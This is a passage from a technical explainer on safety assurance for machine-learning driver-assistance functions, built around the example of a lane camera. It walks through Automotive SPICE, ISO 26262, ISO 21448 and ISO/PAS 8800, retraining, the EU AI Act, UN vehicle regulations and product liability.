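At *level 2*, the team also manages the work. It sets objectives, such as a deadline for testing each new model, plans the people and equipment it needs, compares progress with the plan, and reviews and controls the resulting documents. If it plans for engineers but not the computers that train the model, assessors can rate the practice of determining resources no higher than "partially achieved". VDA allows a photograph of a whiteboard to serve as the strategy for a process, and even accepts an unwritten strategy if there is evidence that people follow it. A functional safety assessor who needs a written test strategy may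 therefore not find one in a level 2 project.

At *level 3*, the company has a standard process, and each project uses a version adapted to its needs. Camera projects then test their models in much the same way, and a new project can learn from the mistakes of earlier ones. The process must fully achieve the level 2 requirements and at least largely achieve those for defining and using the standard process.

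A higher level makes good work easier to repeat, but it does not make the requirements stricter.

### An assurance argument for the lane camera

The main claim for the lane camera could be that its errors do not create an unreasonable risk when the car uses lane keeping in its operational design domain. This claim is too broad to test directly, so the team divides it into smaller ones:

| Claim | Main evidence | What could still be wrong |
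|---|---|---|
| The requirements cover the dangerous errors | HARA and SOTIF analysis | Nobody thought of tar strips |
| Hardware faults rarely cause a dangerous output | Hardware fault analysis | The model makes mistakes on working hardware |
| The training data cover the relevant conditions and have good enough labels | Data set analysis | The model has not learned what the data show |
| Dangerous errors stay within their limits | Test results from the vehicle's computer | The test images are unrepresentative |
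| The team produced this evidence properly | Process ratings, test records and tool checks | The assessors did not see the problem |

The *hardware fault analysis* estimates how often parts fail and how many of those failures the camera detects. For ASIL B, ISO 26262 suggests a target of fewer than one dangerous hardware failure in ten million hours. A supplier can meet this target even if its model follows a tar strip every evening. Even if the carmaker allows the model only one dangerous run of errors in 1,000 hours, that rate is 10,000 times the hardware target, so the carmaker can learn very little about the total risk from the hardware figure.

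The *data set analysis* may show that only 400 of 200,000 training images are of wet roads in the evening. The team can then add more. The added images may help the model learn to tell tar from paint, but the team can only confirm this by testing the model.

The *test results* are the most direct evidence for the main claim. Suppose the limit is one error per 1,000 encounters with a tar strip, and the camera passes 3,000 independent encounters without following the tar. The team can claim with 95% confidence that the camera meets the limit. But if the 3,000 results are images of only ten different strips, the team has closer to ten independent encounters. Ten successes show, at the same confidence, only that the error rate is below about 26%. The stop-sign tests have the same weakness because they also scored individual images.

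The table is simplified. A full argument would also cover software faults, the driver's ability to correct the steering, and monitoring after the sale. ISO/PAS 8800 includes an example structure in Annex B and a section on combining numerical targets with qualitative arguments.

### Why a process rating cannot carry the main claim

Two camera suppliers could both reach level 3 in every machine learning process even if the second supplier's camera is 100 times as likely to steer the car wrongly. For example, the first supplier's model might make a dangerous run of errors once in 1,000 hours, and the second's once in ten hours. Both models would pass their tests if the second supplier's customer had specified a much looser limit.

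A quality engineer could rightly reply that test results can't be trusted without a sound process. If the team trained the model on the test images, or tested one version and delivered another, even a perfect score doesn't show how well the delivered model will perform on the road.

A made-up example gives an idea of how much this matters. Imagine that 200 models go through testing and half of them are safe enough. A sound test passes 80 of the 100 good models and 5 of the 100 bad ones, so about 6% of the models that pass are bad. Now suppose that in one project out of five, the model has already seen the test images, and that such a test passes 95% of all models, good or bad:

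| Share of tests with images the model has seen | Good models that pass | Bad models that pass | Share of passing models that are bad |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80 | 5 | 6% |
| 1 in 50 | 80.3 | 6.8 | 8% |
| 1 in 5 | 83 | 23 | 22% |

A carmaker that receives a passing test report should therefore care a great deal about the process behind it. But the process rating is useful here because it indicates how far the test result can be trusted. Without that result, a carmaker that knew only that the supplier keeps its test images separate would still face a 50% chance of getting a bad model. A good process may well also produce more good models, but there is no accepted way to convert a capability level into an error rate.

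The process rating therefore belongs under the claim that the team produced its evidence properly. The team's own log of its test runs is better evidence for that claim because it applies to the model in the car. The rating may be ten months old and based on a sample of documents about earlier versions.

### A 2025 attempt to join the standards

In *A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles*, Chen, Elizebeth and colleagues (2025) tried to combine evidence from several standards in one argument. Most of them work at the University of Warwick, and one works at Wayve, a British developer of self-driving software.

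They use Assurance 2.0, a method by Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby for building assurance arguments. Unlike older methods, it has engineers write down "defeaters", reasons why a claim might be false, and then either refute each one or accept it openly as a remaining risk. For the lane camera, one defeater would be that the same firm labelled the training and test images and made the same mistake in both. "Side claims" justify a step in the reasoning, for example by stating that a test result is trustworthy.

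Chen and colleagues divide the claim that a vehicle is acceptably safe in three steps:

1. They split it into requirements, verification and validation, and the period after deployment.
2. They divide these phases into 15 stages, such as test planning and incident handling. The stages come from standards for requirements engineering and software testing, and from ISO/TS 5083 for automated driving.
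3. They examine each stage using a checklist from quality management known as 5M1E: man, machine, material, method, measurement and environment.

They credit the checklist to ISO 9001, although that standard does not require it. In their version, "material" includes data sets and requirements, and "measurement" means checking the evidence for the other five factors. Each stage therefore has five factors and five checks, so the whole argument has at least 150 parts. Drawing so many by hand would be slow, so they created 15 spreadsheets to record them.

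#### What the Wayve example contains

The case study applies the framework to Wayve's AV2.0, in which a single neural network performs the entire driving task. It presents three of the 15 spreadsheets, covering the material used for requirements, the people who do the testing and the methods used after deployment.

The entries list types of evidence but contain no results, such as how often the car made a mistake. For test execution, the evidence is the CVs of the test engineers, the test lead and the developers, along with reports confirming that they are qualified. For the methods used after deployment, the evidence is documented techniques and audit reports on them.

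The case study therefore shows that engineers can sort evidence for a real system into this structure. It does not establish that AV2.0 is safe or test whether the structure helps people find gaps. The framework covers stages and factors, not hazards, although Chen and colleagues say that it ensures "exhaustive coverage" of safety arguments. A team could fill in all 150 parts for the lane camera without mentioning tar strips. The spreadsheets also have no column for defeaters, though one would prompt someone to ask about the labels.

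The researchers also plan to develop software that turns the spreadsheets into diagrams, and they want to find ways to quantify confidence in the evidence. They acknowledge that their present, mostly qualitative criteria are not sufficient for complex evidence.

#### One process for several standards

Companies can also combine the standards in their daily work. The open-source project Eclipse S-CORE, which develops a software platform for vehicles, publishes a description of its development process. The description has sections for ISO 26262, Automotive SPICE 4.0, ISO/SAE 21434 (cybersecurity) and ISO PAS 8926 (reuse of existing software). The Automotive SPICE section has entries for all four machine learning engineering processes.

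This approach lets engineers follow one process and use one test report for several standards. But the mapping is only a plan for meeting the requirements, so someone has to check a project's reports to show that it met them. The list of standards also leaves out ISO 21448 and ISO/PAS 8800, so a team that adopted the process for a lane camera would still have to add the search for dangerous conditions and the assurance argument for the model.

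### The release decision

The person who releases the lane function needs to know that all the evidence applies to the version going into the car, but the evidence is produced at different times. For example, the process assessment may have taken place in March and the hardware analysis may have been finished in May, before the team trained the final model in September. The March rating can still be useful in September, but the final model needs its own test report even if the team already has one for the August model.

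Automotive SPICE has a process for product releases, though it is optional in the scope that VDA recommends. The release note has to describe what has changed since the previous version. If the note contradicts the results of verification or validation, assessors can rate the performance of the release process no higher than "partially achieved". The rule lists the system, software and hardware tests it applies to, but not the machine learning model test. A carmaker should therefore compare the release note with the results of the model test.

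The three judgements can also disagree. For instance, the functional safety assessor may recommend acceptance because the camera detects its hardware faults, while the evaluator of the AI argument finds too few tests on wet roads. The carmaker then has to obtain the missing evidence or restrict the function, rather than average the two judgements. It could, for example, switch lane keeping off in heavy rain, but it would then also have to show that the car can recognize heavy rain reliably.

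### What to repeat after retraining

Suppose customers' cars send back recordings in which the camera follows tar strips. The supplier adds 5,000 evening images and retrains the model. The network has the same structure as before, and the function does the same job. Much of the assurance work still has to be repeated because the weights, and therefore the behaviour, have changed:

| Rules | What the companies repeat | What can usually stay |
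|---|---|---|
| Automotive SPICE and the AIST guideline | Checks of the new images and labels, training, both model tests and the release note | The process rating, if it is recent and the team works as before |
| ISO 26262 | Analysis of the change's impact, tests of the converted model, fault tests that depend on the weights, and the affected parts of the safety case | The hazard ratings and the failure rates of the hardware |
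| ISO 21448 | Tests of known dangerous conditions, the search for new ones and the estimate of the remaining risk | The acceptance criterion |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | Data set analysis, model validation, evaluation of the assurance argument and approval | The structure of the argument |

The right-hand column holds only for a change as limited as this one. If the carmaker also raises the maximum speed for lane keeping, the hazard ratings may change. If the new network needs more memory, the hardware analysis has to be updated too.

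ISO/PAS 8800 covers the return to use in a subclause titled "AI re-training, re-validation, re-approval and re-deployment". The order makes sense because the modified model gets a new approval before it goes back into customers' cars. Another subclause covers periodic re-evaluation of the assurance argument, which may be necessary even if the model is unchanged, for instance because road materials have changed. Whether a public authority also has to approve a change is a separate, legal question.

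#### Why testing the repair is not enough

Retraining a model to fix its errors on tar strips can make it worse at something it used to do well. The team therefore has to repeat the whole test, not just the part on tar strips, and look at the images on which the old and new models differ. Suppose the old model made 500 errors on 10,000 test images and the new one makes 450. The new model may have corrected 200 old errors and introduced 150 new ones. If most of the new errors involve yellow markings at roadworks, the car could be more dangerous than before, even though the overall score has improved.

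Road testing is harder to repeat. Kilometres driven with the old model do not count directly towards the three million that the new one would have to drive without an event. The team can run the new model on recordings from those drives and check its estimates of lane position. This is much cheaper than driving the distance again, but a recording cannot show where the car would have gone if the new model had steered it differently, or how the driver would have reacted.

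Fault tests may also need repeating after retraining. When Skoglund and colleagues corrupted the inputs to a battery network, the effect depended on how much weight the network gave to each signal. Retraining can change those weights, so a bit error that was harmless before may now matter.

Companies can do all this only if they still have what they need. VDA advises projects to document their tools and settings well enough for a later team to set them up again, since vendors may stop supporting old versions. It also warns that keeping everything may conflict with privacy and security rules. Recordings from customers' cars, for example, can reveal where people drive. VDA's solution is to give access to a selected group of maintainers, in agreement with customers and suppliers.

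### Retraining every week

A supplier that retrains its model once a year can manage the repeated work. Many software teams, however, use continuous integration and continuous delivery (CI/CD), in which automated systems build and test every change so that the team can release a new version at any time. In their thesis at Chalmers University of Technology, Daneshvar-Minabi and Heijkenskjöld investigated how ISO/PAS 8800 could fit into CI/CD.

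In earlier work, updating a safety case for a single bug fix took two weeks or more. At that rate, a team that retrained its model every week would complete at most 26 of the 52 safety case updates needed in a year, and the safety case would fall further behind the model in the car each month.

#### The Chalmers interviews

The study's first round consisted of interviews with 12 people, including functional safety engineers, researchers and business developers. They had a median of 25 years' experience in industry, and two thirds were based in Sweden. In the second round, six other practitioners commented on two diagrams based on those interviews. The diagrams cover five of the clauses of ISO/PAS 8800.

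Interviewees described problems at every stage of development. One said programmers often write the software first and leave the hazard analysis until afterwards. Another said nobody can realistically produce a full safety case for each of thousands of updates, and that auditors are usually reasonable about this. The same person said some companies claim to comply with ISO 26262 when they do not. Several wanted the safety work to run alongside development from the start.

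The researchers also scored how prominent the five clauses are in each phase of developing a model. Planning scored highest, with 12 points, followed by data work, modelling and verification with 11 each and release with 9. The researchers take this as support for doing more of the safety work early. The recommendation is sensible, but a one-point difference on a scale based on their own judgement and six interviews is weak evidence for it.

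In the second round, participants were fairly comfortable with automating verification, which checks a model against defined requirements. They were more cautious about automating validation, which tests whether the system is safe in the real world, and about automating the work of deriving safety requirements. All of them rejected development without any human involvement. One worried about AI-written hazard analyses that read well but are technically wrong.

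For the lane camera, this suggests that the team could automate the repeated tests and the comparison of the old and new models. A person would examine the differences and decide whether the argument still holds. The team can also agree in advance which changes need a full review. Adding a few hundred images of familiar roads might require only the standard tests and a short review, while a new country or a higher speed would require reopening the hazard and SOTIF analyses.

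The study cannot establish whether such an arrangement would work under ISO/PAS 8800. Daneshvar-Minabi and Heijkenskjöld did not observe any development teams or examine their safety documents, and nobody has tried the diagrams in a real project. Most participants knew the general ideas but had no practical experience with them, so the researchers used ISO 26262 as a stand-in for many of the questions. This is reasonable for documentation and deadlines, which cause similar trouble under both documents, but less helpful for retraining, because ISO 26262 was written for software that changes only when a programmer changes it.

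## What vehicle approval, AI law and product liability require

A carmaker that has accepted the safety argument for its lane function still has to meet the law. In Europe, a public authority must approve each type of vehicle before it goes on sale, while in the United States carmakers certify their own vehicles. Approval law separates quality management from safety much as the standards do, but it rarely requires a particular standard. The distinction hardly matters in a claim for compensation after a crash.

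### The AI Act's exception for vehicles

The EU's AI Act of 2024 sets strict requirements for AI systems it classifies as high-risk. These include safety components of products that need a third-party assessment under other EU laws. Annex I lists those laws in two sections. For products covered by Section A, such as lifts and medical devices, the AI Act's requirements apply directly. Section B includes the laws on vehicle type approval, and most of the Act does not apply to high-risk AI in the products it covers.

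The exception is in Article 2(2), which the EU rewrote in July 2026. Under the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), only three parts of the Act apply fully to high-risk AI in vehicles: Article 6(1) on classification, Article 60a on real-world testing, and Articles 102 to 112, which mostly amend other laws. The amendment, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, took effect on 27 July, according to ERTICO's *Digital Omnibus on AI Enters into Force* (2026). The amendment also postponed the requirements for high-risk AI in Annex I products to 2 August 2028. Those requirements do not apply directly to vehicles, so that date is not a deadline for the lane camera.

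The exception covers only high-risk AI. A voice assistant that books restaurants is not a safety component, so the Act's ordinary rules still apply to it, including the duty to tell people they are dealing with an AI unless this is obvious.

A component is a safety component if its purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, or if its "failure or malfunctioning" endangers them. The 2026 amendment excludes AI used solely for non-safety aspects of convenience or user assistance, unless its failure would endanger health and safety. The lane camera therefore counts as a safety component if it feeds the steering, but probably not if it only draws a line on the dashboard.

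The definition has no equivalent of the QM rating. In the hands-off example by Abbaspour and colleagues, the module that checks the road got a QM rating partly because the dangerous situation was rare. Its failure could still seriously injure someone, so a carmaker would struggle to argue that the module is not a safety component.

The phrase "failure or malfunctioning" also sounds like the wording of ISO 26262, which does not cover a model that works as built but mistakes tar on the road for paint. This exclusion makes little difference to the classification, because a camera used to steer the car can also fail in the ordinary sense, and one dangerous kind of failure is enough to make it a safety component.

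### Which AI Act requirements can still reach a car

Articles 107 and 109 of the AI Act amend the two main EU laws on vehicle approval. Since 27 July 2026, the European Commission has had to take Articles 8 to 15 of the Act into account for AI safety components when it adopts certain detailed rules under those laws. Articles 8 to 15 cover risk management, data, documentation, record keeping, information for users, human oversight, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity.

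*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), which sets approval rules for fully automated vehicles, is an obvious place for such requirements. Its latest consolidated version dates from March 2026, four months before the duty began. The EU expects vehicle laws to include requirements corresponding to Articles 8 to 15 "in due course", but has set no deadline.

Quality management is not on the list. The AI Act requires a quality management system in Article 17, which belongs to a different section. The EU could have included it, as the treatment of machinery shows. The 2026 amendment moved machinery from Section A to Section B, but with firmer instructions for the Commission:

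| AI Act subject | Vehicles | Machinery |
|---|---|---|
| Risk, data, documentation, oversight and accuracy (Articles 8 to 15) | Commission must take them into account | New rules must reflect the relevant requirements |
| Quality management system (Article 17) | Not included | New rules must reflect it |
| Monitoring after sale and incident reports (Articles 72 and 73) | Not included | New rules must reflect them |
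| Deadline | None | 2 August 2028 |

The AI Act therefore also separates quality management from safety, but divides them slightly differently. Article 10 requires training, validation and test data to meet quality criteria. An Automotive SPICE assessor would check this under data management, whereas the AI Act puts it among the requirements that can apply to vehicles. An approval authority may one day ask how many of the lane camera's training images show wet roads and who checked the labels, but it would have no reason under the AI Act to ask for an AI quality management system.

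EU countries may also let companies test high-risk vehicle AI in real-world conditions to see whether it meets Articles 8 to 15 of the AI Act, even though those requirements do not yet apply to cars. The country must first adopt a framework and notify the Commission, and the company must agree a test plan with the authority.

### Whether a carmaker needs EN 18286

The European standards bodies wrote EN 18286 for companies that must comply with Article 17. The German standards body DIN (2026) lists its September 2026 edition under the title *Quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*.

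The draft standard, which DIN (2026) published in February, follows the law closely, as its contents list shows. It has clauses on identifying regulatory requirements, verification and validation, data management, suppliers, monitoring after sale and reporting serious incidents. One subclause covers changes that a company has determined in advance, which could be useful for a model that a team retrains regularly. Annexes relate the draft to ISO 9001 and to ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard for AI management systems.

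A carmaker does not need EN 18286 for a safety component in a type-approved car, because Article 17 of the AI Act does not apply there. The camera supplier might need the standard for other customers. If it sells the same model for driverless forklifts, it will come under the machinery rules, which have to reflect Article 17 by August 2028. Until machinery has its own AI standards, manufacturers may rely on those the EU has officially referenced for the AI Act. Like an ISO 9001 certificate, an EN 18286 certificate would cover the supplier, not the camera.

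### What approval of driver assistance involves

Many of Europe's technical rules for vehicles come from a 1958 United Nations agreement whose members recognize each other's approvals. A lane function that only corrects drift can stay under UN Regulation No 79, the older rule on steering. A Level 2 system, which continuously assists with both steering and speed, generally falls under *UN Regulation No 171* (2024), from the UN Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE).

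Regulation 171 requires the manufacturer to have thoroughly assessed the system's "functional and operational safety". The authority audits the manufacturer's documents, the system is tested on tracks and public roads, and the manufacturer monitors the cars in use.

The European Commission's 2022 regulation on automated vehicles uses the term "operational safety" in place of SOTIF. It defines this as the absence of unreasonable risk from functional insufficiencies such as missed detections, disturbances such as fog or sunlight, and reasonably foreseeable misuse. Its definition of functional safety is nearly the same as the one in ISO 26262. Approval law therefore distinguishes faults from insufficiencies and calls for evidence on both.

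UNECE also allows for the limits of assistance systems. Regulation 171 uses "shall" for what a system must always do, "shall aim to" where outside disturbances may affect the result, and "shall be designed to" where an authority can check the design more easily than the performance. The driver stays responsible, but UNECE recognizes that drivers pay less attention as systems get better. The system must therefore monitor the driver, give warnings and finally stop the car if the driver does not respond. A carmaker cannot dismiss the hands-off example just by saying the driver was responsible.

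Regulation 171 defines a "safety-critical occurrence" as a collision, with the system on, in which someone needs medical assistance or a device such as an airbag deploys. If the car follows a tar strip and the driver pulls it back in time, that does not count. A carmaker that monitored its cars in use by counting only safety-critical occurrences would not notice the problem until a crash.

The introduction to Regulation 171 mentions neither ISO 26262 nor ISO 21448. The regulation took effect in September 2024, three months before ISO published ISO/PAS 8800. UN Regulation No 157, an older rule for Level 3 lane keeping, mentions ISO 26262 and the predecessor of ISO 21448 in a provision that requires auditors to be competent in both. This is only a weak connection to the standards, but a manufacturer whose auditor knows them well has good reason to use them.

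Type approval covers quality management under "conformity of production". The authority checks that the manufacturer can keep building vehicles that match the approved type, and it accepts a suitable ISO 9001 certificate as evidence in the initial check. For the lane camera, conformity of production means that every car gets the approved version of the model. The safety assessment covers whether that version is good enough.

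### The new UN rules on automated driving

On 24 June 2026 the UN's forum for vehicle regulations adopted global rules for systems that perform the whole driving task, as reported in Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). The rules consist of UN Regulation No 185, under the 1958 agreement, and Global Technical Regulation (GTR) No 26, under a 1998 agreement that includes the United States and China. The GTR takes effect in a country only when that country adopts it in its own law.

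Regulation 185 is not yet in force. The United Nations (2026) notified member countries of it on 30 July, and it will take effect after six months, at the end of January 2027, unless more than a fifth of them object.

#### A safety management system and a safety case

Manufacturers will need an audited safety management system that covers the full life cycle of an automated driving system, according to UN News (2026). Draft guidance on the rules, summarized by the document service GlobalAutoRegs (2026), covers the company's safety policy, organizational structure, training and communication channels. An ISO 9001 auditor would recognize all of these subjects, but the authority assesses whether they keep the automated driving system safe.

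The manufacturer also needs a safety case for the particular driving system, with claims, arguments and evidence. This is much like the assurance argument in ISO/PAS 8800, but it covers the whole system instead of one AI component. According to the session reports that accompany GlobalAutoRegs' *Draft Guidance and Interpretation Document for the ADS Regulations* (2026), the co-chair from Japan told the UN forum that the rules rely more on the management system, safety case and monitoring than on strict pass/fail tests.

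The rules set one benchmark that ISO 21448 leaves to the company. Under the UN regulation, the system must be at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver (Inside Global Tech, *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems*, 2026). The European Commission's 2022 regulation instead compares the system with manually driven vehicles in comparable services and situations, which, read literally, includes vehicles with drunk or distracted drivers. Suppose manual driving in a certain kind of traffic causes 150 severe injuries per billion hours, and would cause 100 if all drivers were competent and careful. An automated system that causes 120 would pass the Commission's comparison and fail the UN's.

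None of the duties that Inside Global Tech describes requires a manufacturer to follow ISO 26262, ISO 21448 or ISO/PAS 8800. The suppliers' association CLEPA, whose experts helped develop the UN safety framework, calls it "strictly technology-neutral" in *Automated driving moves closer to deployment as UN adopts global safety framework* (2026). A manufacturer can build its safety case from work done under the three standards, but the authority still has to judge that case.

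#### What the UN has left open

The official guidance on interpreting the rules is not due for adoption until March 2027. In September the United Kingdom pointed out that Regulation 185 contains requirements with no specific assessment provisions, and assessment provisions with no corresponding requirements. Two authorities could therefore assess the same safety case quite differently.

Japan has asked the UN group to look at driving systems that use a single end-to-end model. It is concerned that authorities can't see how such a model decides, that the model's behaviour may be hard to reproduce, and that investigators may not find the cause of an accident. The group has until January 2029 to propose amendments.

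The United Kingdom has also raised the possibility of approving an automated driving system separately from the car. A supplier could then obtain its own approval, and authorities would not have to repeat the assessment for every vehicle that uses the system. But the supplier might withhold information from the carmaker, and legal responsibility could become unclear. Companies already have both problems with interface agreements.

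### The United States and China

No US authority approves a new car model before it goes on sale. The manufacturer certifies that the car meets the federal safety standards, and NHTSA can investigate later. According to Inside Global Tech, no federal safety rule for automated driving systems was in force as of May 2026.

NHTSA is instead updating its voluntary guidance. On 31 July 2026 it opened a year-long comment period on possible chapters, including safety management systems, safety cases, and verification and validation. It had already asked the public, in its *Notice and Request for Comment*, about the draft GTR and how the US position might relate to future domestic action.

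Turning the GTR into a US safety standard would be difficult because US law requires federal vehicle safety standards to be stated in objective terms. *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), by the law firm Sidley, describes the GTR's approach as "safety assurance" instead of explicit performance metrics. A braking distance is easily stated in objective terms, but competent reviewers can disagree about whether a safety case is convincing.

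If the tar strips reveal a safety-related defect, a US carmaker has to recall the cars, even if they meet every federal standard. This applies whether the cause was a fault or an insufficiency.

China comes closest to writing the division between the ISO standards into its rules. In 2021 its Ministry of Industry and Information Technology issued an opinion on market access for connected vehicles. Under it, cars with automated driving functions have to meet process requirements for functional safety, SOTIF and cybersecurity, and pass tests in simulation, on closed tracks and on real roads. A company with a process for ISO 26262 alone would not meet these requirements. The ministry does not cite the ISO standards, though China has published national versions of both ISO 26262 and ISO 21448.

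In January 2026 China's representative told the UN working party that China's forthcoming national regulation was based on the draft GTR, with additional and more detailed provisions. A manufacturer can probably reuse much of its UN safety case in China, but should expect extra requirements.

### Product liability after 9 December 2026

The EU's new Product Liability Directive applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. This cutoff applies to each individual car, not to the model, so two cars with identical lane cameras could come under different rules if the carmaker first supplied one on 8 December and the other on 10 December.

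The Directive treats software, including AI, as a product. An injured person can claim against both the carmaker and the manufacturer of a defective component, such as the supplier of the lane model. The claimant must show that the product was defective and that the defect caused damage, but does not have to prove negligence. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires.

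If the car follows a tar strip and hits a cyclist, the cyclist doesn't have to show whether the cause was a failed memory cell or too few wet roads in the training images. A QM rating would not help the carmaker much, because the public is entitled to expect a certain level of safety whatever rating the engineers chose.

The engineers' documents can still decide the case, because the court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence once a claim is plausible. A SOTIF analysis that identified tar as a danger would be very damaging if the company then released the system without any countermeasure. A careful analysis with good test results could help the defence.

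Liability also depends on retraining and updates. A manufacturer can normally defend itself by showing that the defect probably did not exist when it put the product on the market, but it loses this defence if the defect comes from software under its control or from the lack of an update needed to keep the product safe. If customers' cars have been sending back recordings of tar errors for a year, the carmaker cannot defend itself by arguing that the model seemed good enough at launch.

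#### What a standard proves in court

A voluntary standard such as ISO/PAS 8800 has much less legal effect than a mandatory requirement:

| Situation | Effect under the Directive |
|---|---|
| The product breaks a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent this kind of damage | The court presumes a defect, and the company can try to rebut it |
| The company did not follow a voluntary standard | No automatic presumption, but the claimant can use it as evidence |
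| The company followed a voluntary standard | Evidence for the company, but not a defence in itself |
| Complying with a legal requirement caused the defect | The company has a defence |
| The company fails to disclose evidence that the court ordered | The court presumes a defect, and the company can try to rebut it |

A company may also argue that nobody could have discovered the defect given the state of scientific and technical knowledge, although countries can restrict this defence. The test is the most advanced knowledge accessible at the time, not what the company knew. If researchers had already published a paper on cameras that follow tar strips, pointing to a standard that did not mention the problem would be a weak defence.

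German courts have long taken a similar view of industry practice. In 2009 the Federal Court of Justice considered the case of a driver whose side airbags had gone off when the car went over potholes. It held that a manufacturer must take the safety measures that the latest science and technology make possible, and that the usual practice in an industry can lag behind them. ISO/PAS 8800 may be better than the usual practice, but by the same reasoning it can also lag behind the latest science and technology.

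### Should approval require ISO/PAS 8800?

The best argument for making ISO/PAS 8800 a condition of approval is that general rules leave too much to each authority. A safety case can look complete but contain nothing about who labelled the test images, and an authority with few machine learning experts might not ask. Because countries under the 1958 agreement recognize each other's approvals, a camera approved after a weak assessment in one country can be used on roads in many others. A mandatory standard would at least make every authority ask about datasets, labels and retraining. It would also help injured people, because if a company ignored the standard, its product could be presumed defective.

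The main difficulty with making ISO/PAS 8800 mandatory is that it offers guidance rather than a pass-or-fail test, so approval authorities would still have to judge whether the evidence was good enough. A mandate might even do harm if authorities accepted a certificate of compliance instead of making that judgement.

Timing also makes it difficult to cite the 2024 document in a regulation. ISO has just begun work on the ISO 8800 series that will follow it, and the UN group may take until 2029 to propose its next amendments. A regulation that named the 2024 edition could tie manufacturers to it long after ISO had replaced it, while one that always referred to the newest edition would let an ISO committee change the law. People would also have to buy a document from ISO to find out what the law requires. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2024 that the public interest justified free access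 to certain toy safety standards because they formed part of EU law.

Ullrich and colleagues favour open standards and regulations that serve as non-binding guidelines, so that developers can try new methods. They also find that AI safety standards for cars lag behind general AI standards in how they treat data and the product life cycle. This gap is a reason not to fix the present standards in law, but also a reason not to leave data entirely to voluntary guidelines. In *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* (2026), the advocacy director of the motoring federation FIA similarly calls the UN rules the beginning of an evolving framework, not a "definitive validation of this technology".

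The Netherlands proposed a compromise in October 2026. Manufacturers would have an AI management system covering data, model development, testing, changes and monitoring, in line with ISO 26262, ISO 21448 and ISO/IEC 42001. Authorities would not need to see AI tests for particular products or re-approve model updates. This would be practical for companies that retrain models often, but it relies on evidence about the organization instead of the model. If authorities stop re-approving updates, they should at least be able to demand the test results for the version now in customers' cars.

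For now, it would be better for the law to specify what a safety case must show and let manufacturers choose the method. The safety case would have to show which conditions the data cover, who checked the labels independently, how often dangerous errors occur and what work the company repeated after retraining. A manufacturer could follow ISO/PAS 8800, or use another method if it explained why that was at least as good. Once ISO has published requirements in the new series that an assessor can check, and companies have used them on real projects, the case for making them mandatory will be much stronger.
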